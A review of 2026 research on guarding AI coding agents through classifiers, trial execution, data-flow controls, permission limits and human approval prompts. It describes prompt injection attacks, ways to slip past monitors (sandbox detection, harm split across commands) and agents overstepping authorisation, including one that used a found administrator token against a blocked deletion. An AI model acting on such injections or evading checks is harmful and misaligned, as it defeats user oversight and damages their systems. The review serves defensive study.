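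OpenAI's equivalent for Codex has a similar limit on what it covers. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which Codex works freely inside a sandbox and a second agent reviews only its requests to act outside. In an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions at OpenAI, 720 went to the reviewer, which refused seven. On synthetic tests, it caught 90.3% of overeager actions and 99.3% of prompt injections that tried to run code, steal secrets or upload data. Because these tests used constructed cases, the implied 9.7% miss rate for overeager actions is not comparable with Anthropic's 17%, and neither is the 81%. Trębacz and colleagues state that the reviewer never sees what happens inside the sandbox and that it offers no guarantee.

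### Running the command before approving it

A reader cannot tell what some commands will do from their text alone. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) begins with the example of a developer who asks an agent to remove old build files and recompile. The agent proposes "make clean && make", a standard command that runs whatever instructions the project's Makefile contains. In one project, "clean" deletes the build folder, while in another it deletes the source code and the repository's history. A check that receives only the command gets the same input in both cases.

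Their system, CAPER, runs the command before deciding whether to allow it. It takes a snapshot of the agent's container, runs the command with the network switched off, and holds back the output. It then condenses a record of the run into a short report listing changed files, attempted connections and any credentials the command read. A model compares the report with the user's request. If the model approves, the changes stay and the agent receives the output. If it refuses, CAPER restores the snapshot and sends the agent the reason.

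Wu and colleagues tested CAPER on the benchmark from *SABER* (Hu, Tang and colleagues, 2026). The benchmark puts agents into realistic project folders and judges harm by the commands they run and the state they leave behind. Some folders contain planted instructions. Others contain nothing malicious but offer both a careful and a reckless way to do the job. In the rest, something in the folder, such as a note in a README file, shows that carrying out the request as worded would be dangerous.

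Hu and colleagues ran 13 models with no permission check. Excluding runs in which a model failed to act or refused needlessly, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, caused harm 54.7% of the time. Across all the models, the harm rate was 70% with planted instructions and 68% with no attacker, a surprisingly small difference given that prompt injection gets most of the attention in agent security. The rate was highest, at 83%, where the folder itself contained the warning.

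Wu and colleagues audited SABER's judging rules and found false alarms, such as counting a search for the word "scp" as a use of the file-copying program of that name. They corrected the rules, kept the 682 tasks that need only a shell, and counted harm as a share of all tasks. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 79.6% in the original study and 52.7% in theirs, so comparing percentages within one study is much safer than comparing them across the two.

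The researchers built a second benchmark of 102 tasks in which a harmless-looking tool secretly deletes or overwrites a file. Each task has a safe twin with the same request and command, but its tool does only what it should, so blocking the twin is always a mistake.

| Check | SABER: harm | SABER: safe completion | Hidden harm: harm | Safe twins blocked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 19.7% | 57.4% | 71.6% | – |
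| Qwen3Guard | 16.0% | 52.1% | 67.6% | 0.0% |
| TS-Guard | 18.8% | 44.7% | 94.1% | 8.8% |
| Auto mode, substitute models | 14.8% | 44.0% | 62.7% | 3.9% |
| CAPER inside Claude Code | 10.0% | 45.5% | 6.9% | 2.0% |
| CAPER | 6.7% | 48.6% | 7.8% | 1.0% |

With each of the five checks that read text, including two not shown in the table, harm still occurred in 14.8% to 18.8% of SABER tasks. The auto mode result comes from running the official Claude Code program with GLM-5.3-Flash as the agent and OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna as the classifier. It therefore tests Anthropic's rules and choice of evidence, but gives little indication of how well Anthropic's own models would apply them.

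The fairest comparison is between auto mode and CAPER inside Claude Code, because both used the same agent, judging model and surrounding software. On SABER, the agent caused harm in 14.8% of tasks with auto mode and in 10.0% with CAPER, which judges observed effects. On the hidden-harm tasks, the two rates were 62.7% and 6.9%. The SABER gain is useful but moderate. The much larger gain on the hidden-harm tasks is expected, because they were designed so that the text would not reveal the harm.

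Auto mode blocked the harmful command in 3.9% of the dangerous tasks and the matching harmless command in 3.9% of their twins. This is no better than chance, as Xu's bound predicts when both cases look the same to the monitor. CAPER, which gives its judging model a report on the command's effects, blocked 84.3% of the harmful commands and 1.0% of the harmless ones. Without that report, the same model blocked 61.8% of the harmless commands, so stricter judgement did not make up for the missing evidence.

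When a model read the tool's code and predicted the effects, harm fell to 3.9%, slightly lower than with observation. But the check still blocked 61.8% of the twins, apparently because a prediction left the judge too unsure to approve them.

TS-Guard, the filter that Mou and colleagues trained, did worse than no check on the hidden-harm tasks. Wu and colleagues do not explain this, but the filter may have blocked the commands the agent would have used to inspect the tool before running it. That would be consistent with the filter blocking 39% of all commands on these tasks but only 8.8% of the harmful ones.

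On SABER, most of the tasks that CAPER kept from causing harm were left unfinished instead. Harm fell by 13 percentage points, but the share of tasks that ended in safe completion or a sensible refusal rose only from 66.6% without a check to 67.8% with CAPER. The share that ended with neither harm nor a good outcome must therefore have risen from about 14% to 25%. Preventing the harm is usually worth leaving those tasks unfinished, but a company would notice the difference.

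The method works only for commands that can be run on trial first. CAPER can roll back a container but not a message that has already been sent. If the coding agent's database is on another server, the trial run would show an attempted connection but not the deletion of live records. A tool could also detect the sandbox and do no harm until the real run, or spread the damage over several commands that look harmless. Neither benchmark includes an attacker who uses either tactic.

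Anthropic has since taken a small step in the same direction, partly in response to attacks devised by the safety company Apollo Research. Before running a command that could discard unsaved work, Claude Code now checks whether there is any and passes the answer to the classifier. It also checks whether code is about to go to a public or private repository. The text of a command doesn't contain these facts, and looking them up takes far less work than a trial run.

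### How much the check adds to the model

A low rate of harm may reflect a good check, or a model that rarely tries anything harmful. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test that shows how hard it can be to tell which. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs, an outside evaluator, to attack agents with 72 prompt-injection scenarios, ten times each. A successful attack would have led to stolen data, fraud or phishing.

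With auto mode on, none of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5. With the permission checks switched off, the average success rate was only 0.09%. If that average covers the same three models with 720 attempts each, it amounts to two successful attacks out of 2,160. Auto mode may have stopped both, but the difference between two and zero could easily be due to chance.

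The safeguards' miss rate is the share of attacks they fail to stop, among those that would succeed against an unguarded agent. Multiplying it by the success rate without safeguards gives the success rate with them. For GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, 19.03% of attacks succeeded without safeguards and 5.83% succeeded with Auto-review on, so the miss rate was about 31%. For the Claude models, so few attacks succeeded without safeguards that the miss rate can hardly be estimated from this test. For example, a check that stops two attacks out of two could still have a true miss rate as high as 78%.

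The comparison between the companies is less reliable than the comparisons within each. The testers had tuned the attacks against an older Claude model, the agents ran at different reasoning settings, and the tests used neither company's browser safeguards. OpenAI had also released a newer version of Auto-review before Anthropic published the results.

Safeguards had more attacks left to stop in earlier models. Anthropic tested browser agents against an attacker who adapted over up to 100 attempts, and found that the safeguards of the time greatly reduced successful attacks. VentureBeat, drawing on the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, reports that safeguards had a much smaller proportional effect for an agent that operates a graphical interface, measured after 200 attempts.

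| Agent and setting | Success without safeguards | Success with safeguards | Share removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4, browser | 13.8% | 2.0% | 86% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, browser | 8.0% | 1.4% | 83% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface, 200 attempts | 78.6% | 57.1% | 27% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Trajectory Labs scenarios | 19.03% | 5.83% | 69% |
| Latest Claude models, Trajectory Labs scenarios | 0.09% | 0% | Too few attacks to tell |

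The table shows that the setting matters as much as the model, but it does not show a trend, because the safeguards differ from row to row. The same Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment with no safeguards. Opus 5 may not be immune without its guardrail. The Decoder reports that attempts against it had a zero success rate on 129 browser scenarios only with auto mode on.

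On SABER, which includes tasks with planted instructions and tasks with no attacker, changing the model again seems to reduce harm more than adding a text-based check. In Wu and colleagues' unguarded runs, replacing DeepSeek-V3.2 with GLM-5.3-Flash cut harm across all these tasks from 52.7% to 19.7%. The best text-only check reduced it by about another five percentage points, while CAPER reduced it by 13.

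*Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) separates the two contributions in a small test of four coding agents. With no gate and a neutral instruction file, the agents crossed a limit in 4 of 60 runs. In the gated part, the gate refused requests in 5 of 90 steps. The agents rarely tried anything forbidden, but the gate was needed when they did. One agent tried a blocked deletion with every credential it could find, including an administrator's token from a backup file, and the gate refused it seven times.

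When a model rarely misbehaves, a company can't use the combined rate to judge how good its check is. It has to feed the check dangerous actions directly, as Anthropic did with its 52 overeager actions, or let people attack the whole system and adapt as they go. The security researcher Johann Rehberger took the second approach soon after the Trajectory Labs results appeared. *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (Willison, 2026) relays his report of an attack on auto mode that works about 80% of the time. The 720 failed attempts show that a fixed set of attacks tuned against an older model no longer works, but they don't show how much an attacker could achieve by studying the current one.

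## Controlled tests of fixed limits on access

Auto mode and similar checks fail when a model misjudges an action. Ordinary software enforces fixed limits, such as a database account that can't delete records, regardless of what any model concludes. Companies used such limits long before they had chatbots, so they are strong candidates to carry over to agents unchanged. Tests need to measure how much useful work these limits prevent and how well people can set them for a system whose tasks keep changing.

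### One task under four kinds of limit

In a task from *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025), a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. To complete the list, the agent must summarise the user's recent emails and post the summary to the user's own account on Slack, a workplace messaging service. One of those emails contains a prompt injection telling the agent to forward the whole inbox to an outside address.

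A sandbox would keep the agent's code away from the rest of the computer, but it wouldn't stop the forwarding if the agent had a working email tool. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) says more generally that sensitive data can leave a sandbox in a plausible message once the sandbox permits email.

Under least privilege, the agent would get only the access this task requires, which is reading email and posting to Slack. Its credentials wouldn't let it send email, so the forwarding would fail. But if the user wanted the agent to reply to Alice the next day, that would fail too. Either someone would have to adjust the credentials for each task, or the agent would have to keep permission to send email, which most of its tasks don't need.

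An allowed-command list names the commands or tool calls that may run and blocks everything else. It can also restrict the details of a call. A list that permits email only to Alice would allow the reply but block the forwarding.

Data-flow rules apply to information rather than to tools. *SPA* (2026) distinguishes confidentiality rules, which keep sensitive data from unauthorized recipients, from integrity rules, which keep untrustworthy data from influencing important actions. A confidentiality rule could block any message that sends the contents of a private inbox to an outsider, while allowing other messages to the same person. An integrity rule could prevent the attacker's text from triggering any message. Both kinds of rule require software that tracks where each piece of data came from, which is hard to add to an ordinary agent because it mixes everything it reads in one context.

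Least privilege also assumes that somebody knows what a task needs. *Aletheia* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests this by experiment, using the instruction files that coding agents read when they open a project. In its example, a developer asks an agent to rename a function, but the project's instruction file also tells the agent to upload an archive to an outside server. The system runs the task with every permission the file requests, then repeats it with one permission removed. If the renamed function still passes its tests without network access, the task didn't need that access. The method flagged all 314 malicious files and three of 85 harmless ones, at an average cost of 22 cents per file. Each result applies only to the task that was run, and its reliability depends on the tests that define success.

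### CaMeL and Progent

CaMeL (Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) builds data-flow control into the agent. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. A planning model reads only the user's request and the tool descriptions, then writes a short program that fixes which tools to call and under what conditions. A second model, which has no tools, reads emails and web pages and returns information such as a summary. An interpreter runs the program, records where each value came from and checks tool calls against policies on where data may go.

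Suppose a user wants to send a colleague a summary of meeting notes. Text hidden in the notes can spoil the summary, but it can't add a step that sends the notes to somebody else, because the planning model never reads that text.

The same separation makes Alice's to-do list a poor fit for CaMeL, since the steps depend on an email that the planning model isn't allowed to read. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reran CaMeL without its data policies and found two unexpected successful attacks, both on a task that told the agent to follow a file's instructions, which it can't do without letting outside text choose its actions.

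Progent puts a list of permitted actions between the agent and its tools, without changing the agent's design. A model writes the first list from the user's request. For Alice's email, this list permits only a search for that email. Once the agent has read it, the model proposes adding permission to read recent emails and post to Slack. A solver, a program that compares the two lists exactly, checks whether the new one permits anything the old one didn't, and if it does, the change needs approval. A change that only removes permissions, such as limiting Slack messages to the user's own account, takes effect immediately. If the attacker's email leads the model to propose permission to send email, that proposal needs approval too.

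Progent therefore still relies on judgement, but mostly when somebody widens the rules. With GPT-4o as the agent, 39.9% of AgentDojo attacks succeeded without Progent and 1.0% with it. On ASB, the figures were 70.3% and 3.9%. The agent completed about as many tasks with Progent as without it. These tests imitated a careless user by automatically approving every request for wider rules. When a person reviewed the rules instead, no attack succeeded. Only 6% of the changes widened the rules, so the reviewer had little to do. However, a reviewer in an experiment is probably more attentive than a busy user.

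Ma and Schmid (2026) tested adapted versions of both systems on the same AgentDojo tasks as their own design, SecureClaw. SecureClaw gives the agent a reference number and a short summary in place of a private document such as an invoice. A separate program sends the invoice only if the recipient and document exactly match what the policy approved.

| Protection | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed under attack | Tasks completed with no attack |
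| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 31.5% | 47.2% | 70.1% |
| Progent | 3.8% | 53.6% | 60.8% |
| CaMeL | 0.0% | 31.0% | 29.9% |
| SecureClaw | 0.6% | 56.6% | 60.8% |

In 629 attempts, no attacks succeeded against CaMeL and four succeeded against SecureClaw, a difference that could easily be chance. CaMeL also completed only 29 of 97 tasks, while SecureClaw completed 59, and that difference is unlikely to be chance. However, Ma and Schmid had more reason to tune SecureClaw, their own system, than the other two, so the gap in completed tasks may be smaller in practice.

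How much CaMeL reduces task completion also depends on how well the model plans. Peters-Gill and colleagues, including one of CaMeL's designers, tested it in systems where a coordinating agent delegates work to other agents. On one set of professional tasks, CaMeL reduced completion by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. The smaller reduction is encouraging for more capable agents, but two models are weak evidence of a trend.

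CaMeL's data policies were switched off in these tests, so the results probably understate how much usefulness an agent loses under full protection. *The LLMbda Calculus* reports reruns in which 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded against one model with the policies off. With the policies on, every attack failed, but the agent's usefulness collapsed. Separating the plan from the data protects the choice of steps, while the policies protect the data that those steps carry, so a company that needs both protections has to accept the loss of usefulness from each.

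Many benchmark tasks also suit these designs unusually well. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) report in *AgentDyn* that only six of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require an agent to change its plan after learning something new. All 60 of their own tasks require this, and all include helpful third-party instructions, such as a login prompt on a checkout page. CaMeL was much less useful on these tasks because it depends on its initial plan. Progent was too, because its model had trouble writing accurate rules for a larger set of tools.

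A planner can prepare for surprises by writing more branches in advance. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) does this for agents that operate a graphical interface, but finds that the added flexibility reduces the protection, because misleading material on the screen can steer the agent into the wrong branch. Agents that work for hours are likely to need more of this flexibility than the agents in these tests, because they have to revise their plans often.

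### How coding agents respond to refusals

Many companies will rely on more conventional limits. Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026), in *Permission Denied*, measured what those cost by running 12 coding agents on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of work done through a command line. Each agent attempted every task three times at each of three levels of restriction:

- At the open level, the agent has full administrator rights, unrestricted network access and a writable file system.
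- At the middle level, it runs as an ordinary user without administrator rights.
- At the strict level, it can also reach only a fixed list of internet domains and write only to a few folders, and further controls prevent it from gaining privileges.

The operating system enforces the limits, and nobody tells the agent about them, so when it reaches one it sees an ordinary error message. Before each run, automated probes test every restriction. If one doesn't work, the software discards the run.

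A strict limit can make a task impossible, which would look like a failure by the agent. To check for this, Davidovich and colleagues replayed the benchmark's own solutions at the strict level, and 50 still worked. They wrote new solutions that complied with the limits for another 32 tasks, and concluded that the remaining seven needed something the limits forbid. They also corrected five automatic graders that required unimportant details, such as the exact folder in which a tool was installed.

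| Outcome on the 82 solvable tasks | Open | Ordinary user | Strict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Success | 72.5% | 66.9% | 65.1% |
| Ran out of time | 12.0% | 14.5% | 16.4% |
| Finished with a wrong solution | 12.8% | 15.5% | 15.5% |
| Stopped early | 2.4% | 2.6% | 2.7% |

Removing administrator rights accounts for 5.6 of the 7.4 percentage points lost, and the strict level's additional limits account for the other 1.8. A company that already runs its agents as ordinary users may therefore be able to restrict their network and file access with little further loss. It would still lose any work that resembles the seven impossible tasks.

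Most of the losses came from the 32 tasks that needed a new solution, where success fell from 70.3% to 54.5%. On the other 50 tasks, it fell only from 73.8% to 71.8%. A company can therefore predict which work a limit will disrupt by replaying known solutions before it deploys an agent.

The limits affected the agents differently. Across all 89 tasks, Grok 4.5's success rate fell by 7.1 percentage points and its average cost per task rose by 167%. Claude Sonnet 5's success rate fell by 18.3 points and its cost rose by 21%. With three attempts per task, these results are stronger evidence that the effects vary widely between agents than of how the agents rank.

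Agents seldom gave up when they were refused access. Early stops barely increased, and runs that hit the network limit averaged 10.5 refusals. Davidovich and colleagues read 200 strict-level runs by one agent, GPT-5.6 Luna in Codex, on two tasks. They attributed almost all the extra cost to the agent building substitutes for whatever was blocked, such as by compiling a missing tool from its source code.

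In these runs the substitutes stayed within the limits, and users would often welcome them. But the same persistence gives an agent more chances to find a gap in the limits, so OpenAI's experience with a model that left its sandbox is relevant. *Permission Denied* measures the downsides of the limits, but doesn't test how well they would contain an agent trying to escape.

### When access is wider than the request

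Even careful limits usually permit more than the user asked for. An agent that needs to delete one file in a folder can often delete the others too. Three benchmarks deliberately leave such access open and record how agents use it.

*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents AuthorizationBench, which expands 44 real cases in which an agent exceeded its instructions into 286 tasks. In one task, a user asks the agent to diagnose a programming error and consult a forum. The agent finds the fix but also posts a reply containing sensitive code from the user's account. Each task specifies in advance which actions would exceed the request, and the agent can always finish without them.

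Zhang and colleagues ran four models in three kinds of agent software, each at two levels of reasoning effort. Agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of 6,864 runs, with rates from 10.5% to 26.6% across the 24 combinations. The rate was almost the same at low reasoning effort (19.3%) as at high (19.1%). Because every task is based on a case in which an agent had overstepped, the overall rate does not show how often agents overstep in ordinary work. The benchmark can also miss violations, because it counts only those specified in advance.

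In 87 matched pairs of tasks, agents overstepped more often under ordinary pressures than under prompt injection (23.5% against 17.6%). Defences such as CaMeL, which focus on untrusted text, would therefore miss much of the problem. If the user's request is vague, the planning model can write an overeager action into the plan without an attacker.

Agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for those that did not. Asking may have prevented some violations, but agents may also ask more often when the boundary is easier to notice.

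AI agents may stop to ask less often than tests of their judgement suggest. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) had ten models judge whether to go ahead with a proposed action, ask permission, request missing information or refuse. In a typical scenario, the right choice depends on one detail, such as whether "clean up" means moving a file to the trash or deleting it permanently. The study then gave the models 48 of the same scenarios as tasks to carry out with tools. Every model stopped to ask less often when acting than when judging, and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's rate fell the most, from 47.5% to 4.2%.

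The two settings differ in several ways, including whether the model is shown a specific action, so the cause of the drop is unclear. The drop is still a good reason not to treat a model's answers about hypothetical actions as evidence of how it will behave. Clear rules helped a great deal. When a written policy settled the question, the three models Pochampally tested decided correctly at least 97% of the time, averaged over cases where the model should act and cases where it should ask.

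Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, found a similar effect when a request stated its scope. They tested Claude Code, with its permission checks off, on 76 harmless tasks in two versions that differed only in whether they stated what the user had authorised. Removing the statement raised the rate of overeager actions from 3.9% to 15.8% with Claude Sonnet 4.6, and from 0% to 17.1% with GLM-4.6. The effect with GLM-4.6 was much smaller, 2.6 percentage points, on a larger set of tasks that also varied in other ways. Stating the scope takes little effort and is probably worthwhile, but its benefit depends heavily on the task.

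Qu and colleagues also found that the surrounding software mattered more than the model. On 500 tasks, Sonnet 4.6 took overeager actions in 27.7% of runs in Claude Code but only 1.1% in OpenHands, which tends to ask before continuing. OpenHands also had a slightly higher average completion rate across three models (74.8% against 69.9%), so it didn't avoid overeager actions by doing less. However, Zhang and colleagues tested three kinds of software, including OpenHands, and found that average violation rates differed by less than two percentage points. OpenHands' advantage may therefore be limited to a particular version or set of tasks. *SNARE* (2026), a follow-up with scenarios designed to bring out overeager behaviour, found it in 19.5% of 10,000 runs across four agent products.

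### Gaps in the limits

A model-based check that misses 17% of dangerous actions still stops most of them, whereas a fixed limit either always blocks a given action or always allows it. An agent gains nothing by repeating an attempt against a correct rule, but if the rule has a gap, every attempt that exploits the gap succeeds. The quality of the rule therefore matters more than the reliability of its enforcement.

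*KedgeFlow* (He and Yu, 2026) describes a system that issues a single-use permission for one exact action, such as taking a particular server out of service. In 6,560 simultaneous attempts to use 82 permissions, each permission worked exactly once. But the system only enforces the policy it is given, and when He and Yu deliberately made that policy too permissive, it authorised a harmful action. The guarantee also holds only if every route to the server passes through the check, and Ji and colleagues' tests of auto mode showed how easily a second route can remain open. He and Yu tested their system only on a mock target.

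Data-flow rules have a similar weakness, because they depend on sensitive data being labelled correctly. When Ma and Schmid made SecureClaw overlook a random 1% of the fields it should have protected, private values leaked in 3.6% of the attacked scenarios. When it overlooked 5%, they leaked in 8.9%. As with permission checks, a low error rate per item can add up to a substantial one per task. An automatic labeller found 99.2% of the protected fields in their test data, but it found all of them in only 88% of the tasks.

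A guarantee can also fail when a company combines systems that are each secure. Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that CaMeL's guarantee doesn't generally extend to several agents that delegate work to one another, because one agent's untrusted data can become part of another's instructions. In their tests, individually protected agents let through only 0.5% of attacks with GPT-4.1 and none with three of the five models. A redesigned version that keeps instructions and data apart between agents blocked every attack.

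Users can undo a sound limit by widening it, and they have a reason to when it keeps interrupting their work. Progent's exact comparison ensures that someone must approve the wider rule, but it doesn't check whether the approval was wise. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) notes that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete policies, which people find hard to write.

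The mechanisms that enforce fixed limits can mostly be reused for agents unchanged, but the limits themselves often have to be chosen again. A support bot does one job, so staff can set its access once, while a general agent needs different access for each request. This favours putting the strictest limits on irreversible actions. Anthropic estimates that these make up 0.8% of tool calls. If they are that rare, requiring separate credentials for them would interrupt little of an agent's work, even when its other limits have to stay loose.

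## Human approval: a controlled study and usage records

Even well-chosen limits leave some actions that somebody has to approve, and most agent products have left that decision to the user. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) gives the usual reasons for having someone watch while the agent works. An agent's mistakes can be harmful or irreversible, developers can't list in advance every sequence of actions a flexible agent might take, and people who review only the finished output miss some errors. Approval prompts are also easy to build, and the user knows what the task is for.

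An approval prompt protects users only if they read it, understand what the action will do, and know whether they want that. A developer whose agent proposes deleting stale records may well know that the database is live, which a classifier often can't tell. But the prompt shows only a command, and it may be the sixtieth the developer has seen that afternoon. Anthropic calls it approval fatigue when people have clicked "approve" so often that they stop paying close attention.

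### One dangerous command per session

In August 2026, Anthropic published a study that compared people's approval decisions with those of auto mode, in which a classifier approves or blocks actions. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers, who knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it would measure. They worked in a test environment, where they responded to an agent's requests for approval. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded the tester's answer. The command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

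The testers refused the command in 13.6% of cases, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic also reported how often only one of the two caught the danger, and the remaining figures can be calculated by subtraction.

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

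These numbers also suggest that a person would add little as a second check. Testers refused six of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed, and those refusals would have lowered the combined miss rate only from 11.0% to 10.4%. They refused about 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked, so the commands it allowed were also harder for people to catch.

Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's refusal rate stayed flat. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the decline compares different people, and some of it could arise because people who approve quickly reach their fiftieth prompt sooner. Fatigue also can't fully explain the approvals, since testers who had seen few prompts still approved about five out of six dangerous commands, so rest alone would improve reviewers only slightly.

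The testers had less reason to be careful than most developers do. The code wasn't theirs, they had nothing to lose, and they may have assumed that a test environment was safe. Someone working on a company's live systems would probably refuse more often, but the study doesn't show how much more. It also doesn't report how often either side wrongly blocked ordinary commands in the sessions. Anthropic commissioned this study of its own product, chose the comparison, and published it when announcing that auto mode would become the default on several plans.

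Auto mode outperformed inattentive people, but careful reviewers would be harder to beat. In March, Anthropic itself wrote that for users who carefully approve every action, auto mode is "arguably a regression". The dangerous commands in Anthropic's study were also clearly dangerous. Auto mode did much worse on Ji and colleagues' requests with unclear limits. A user who recognises a colleague's job by name might do better on such requests, but Anthropic's study didn't test them.

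People have no such advantage when the command doesn't reveal the danger, as in many of the tasks Wu and colleagues used to test CAPER. Willison raised a similar worry about malicious packages in response to the August results. He accepted that constant prompts don't produce safe behaviour, but preferred to keep agents away from data and tools that could do harm.

Anthropic's main reply to doubts about the study's artificial setting is that production records support the same conclusion. Among flagged sessions, those with manual approval contained serious unintended harm more often than those in auto mode. Anthropic's records of how users answer approval prompts on their own projects are also relevant.

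### How users answer on their own projects

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic. This rate alone is weak evidence of how carefully they review the prompts. If one prompt in a thousand were dangerous, a perfect reviewer who refused only the dangerous ones would approve 99.9%. The 3% that users refuse isn't proof of vigilance either, because they also refuse harmless actions that they find unhelpful.

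Stronger evidence is that many users arrange not to be asked. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written at least one rule allowing shell commands without a prompt. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed any shell command and another 43% had rules for interpreters such as Python, which are nearly as permissive because a Python script can run almost anything. The share of users with a hand-made rule was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed altogether, which made the user's skill at spotting dangerous commands irrelevant.

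*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had switched to automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative, for instance because it showed a routine command that ran a script with unknown contents. Some reports fell into both groups. Because the collection includes only cases that ended in damage, it can't show how often prompts prevented damage.

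Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, thirteen times the rate for individual actions. Part of the gap may arise because plans are more often wrong or incomplete, and because sending one back is a normal way to add detail. But users are also well placed to judge whether a plan describes the work they wanted, whereas to judge a shell command they have to work out its technical effect, often in the middle of something else.

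Experienced users seem to shift their attention in the same direction. In its earlier study of agent autonomy, Anthropic found that newer users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while those with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Over a similar range of experience, interruptions rose from about 5% of turns to 9%. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%). Anthropic interprets this pattern as active monitoring, which is plausible. However, an interruption can come after the damage is done, and people who let an agent run freely will have more to interrupt.

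### What independent studies found

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers. The difference is well within chance. Careful code review is therefore a poor sign that a developer also checks the agent's commands, whose effects may never appear in the code.

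Developers who knew about the risks weren't more careful either. Among those aware of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those unaware of one. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how much and how long people had used agents. Awareness probably doesn't cause carelessness, but the result is discouraging for companies that hope to fix approval fatigue with training. The survey relies on self-reports from an unrepresentative sample.

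Laboratory studies can measure how often people catch an agent's mistakes. For *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete Python tasks with a coding agent. In a third of the tasks, the agent's code passed the automatic checks but broke a less obvious requirement. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functionality. Participants fixed the hidden fault in 28 of 71 tasks, or 39%. They still rated their confidence at four or five out of five in 79% of the cases where they missed it.

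Participants who fixed the fault spent nearly twice as long on the task as those who missed it (10.8 minutes against 5.8). Programming skill seemed to help, but experience with agents did not. A visible failure made people more careful only briefly, if at all. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden faults when the previous task had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came between the two. This is weak evidence because the numbers are small and the tasks varied greatly in difficulty, but it fits the way attention fades in Anthropic's study.

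The agents in that study made mistakes, while *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people notice when an attacker has turned the agent against them. Each of 303 participants completed three tasks, such as choosing a job candidate with help from an assistant manipulated by hidden text in a CV. Only 8.6% noticed anything odd when the sole warning was a notice at the start. This rose to 20% with a reminder beside every reply, and to 25% with an alert that interrupted the work when output looked suspicious.

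Li and colleagues also describe an "expert's paradox", in which professionals notice less than general users (6.8% against 9.6% with the opening notice). A difference that small could easily be chance, so the safer conclusion is that expertise gave no visible protection.

Better displays have had mixed results. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues ran three studies, each with 12 people using an agent that browses the web. The standard display listed every step in detail, and people missed small errors that mattered. In a task about the cost of family passes to an aquarium, 10 of 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer. A redesigned display, which showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, helped people find errors faster but didn't meaningfully improve their accuracy. When they missed an error, they were more confident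 that the agent was right. Many who accepted a wrong answer said the agent's process had looked reasonable.

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, got better results by changing the approval prompt. In their example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals, but a prompt injection makes it copy raw invoice rows into the report. The agent then asks for approval to send the report to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are both allowed, so the request looks fine to anyone who doesn't know how the report was made.

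The researchers gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of them harmful, and showed each group of 20 a different prompt.

| What the prompt showed | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Those details, the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
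| The same facts, arranged to show the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people the relevant facts. Arranging those facts around the consequence may have helped further, but the groups were small enough that the difference could be due to chance. The arrangement made no difference for violations that depended on a chain of steps, where people approved 7 of 30 harmful requests with either display.

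Even with the least detailed prompt, these volunteers refused 45% of harmful requests, over three times the share that Anthropic's testers refused. Their task was to judge requests, half of which were attacks, so they had far more reason to look closely. Their results show what people can do when they pay attention and have the facts, while Anthropic's results are closer to what people do when a dangerous request interrupts other work, as approval prompts usually do.

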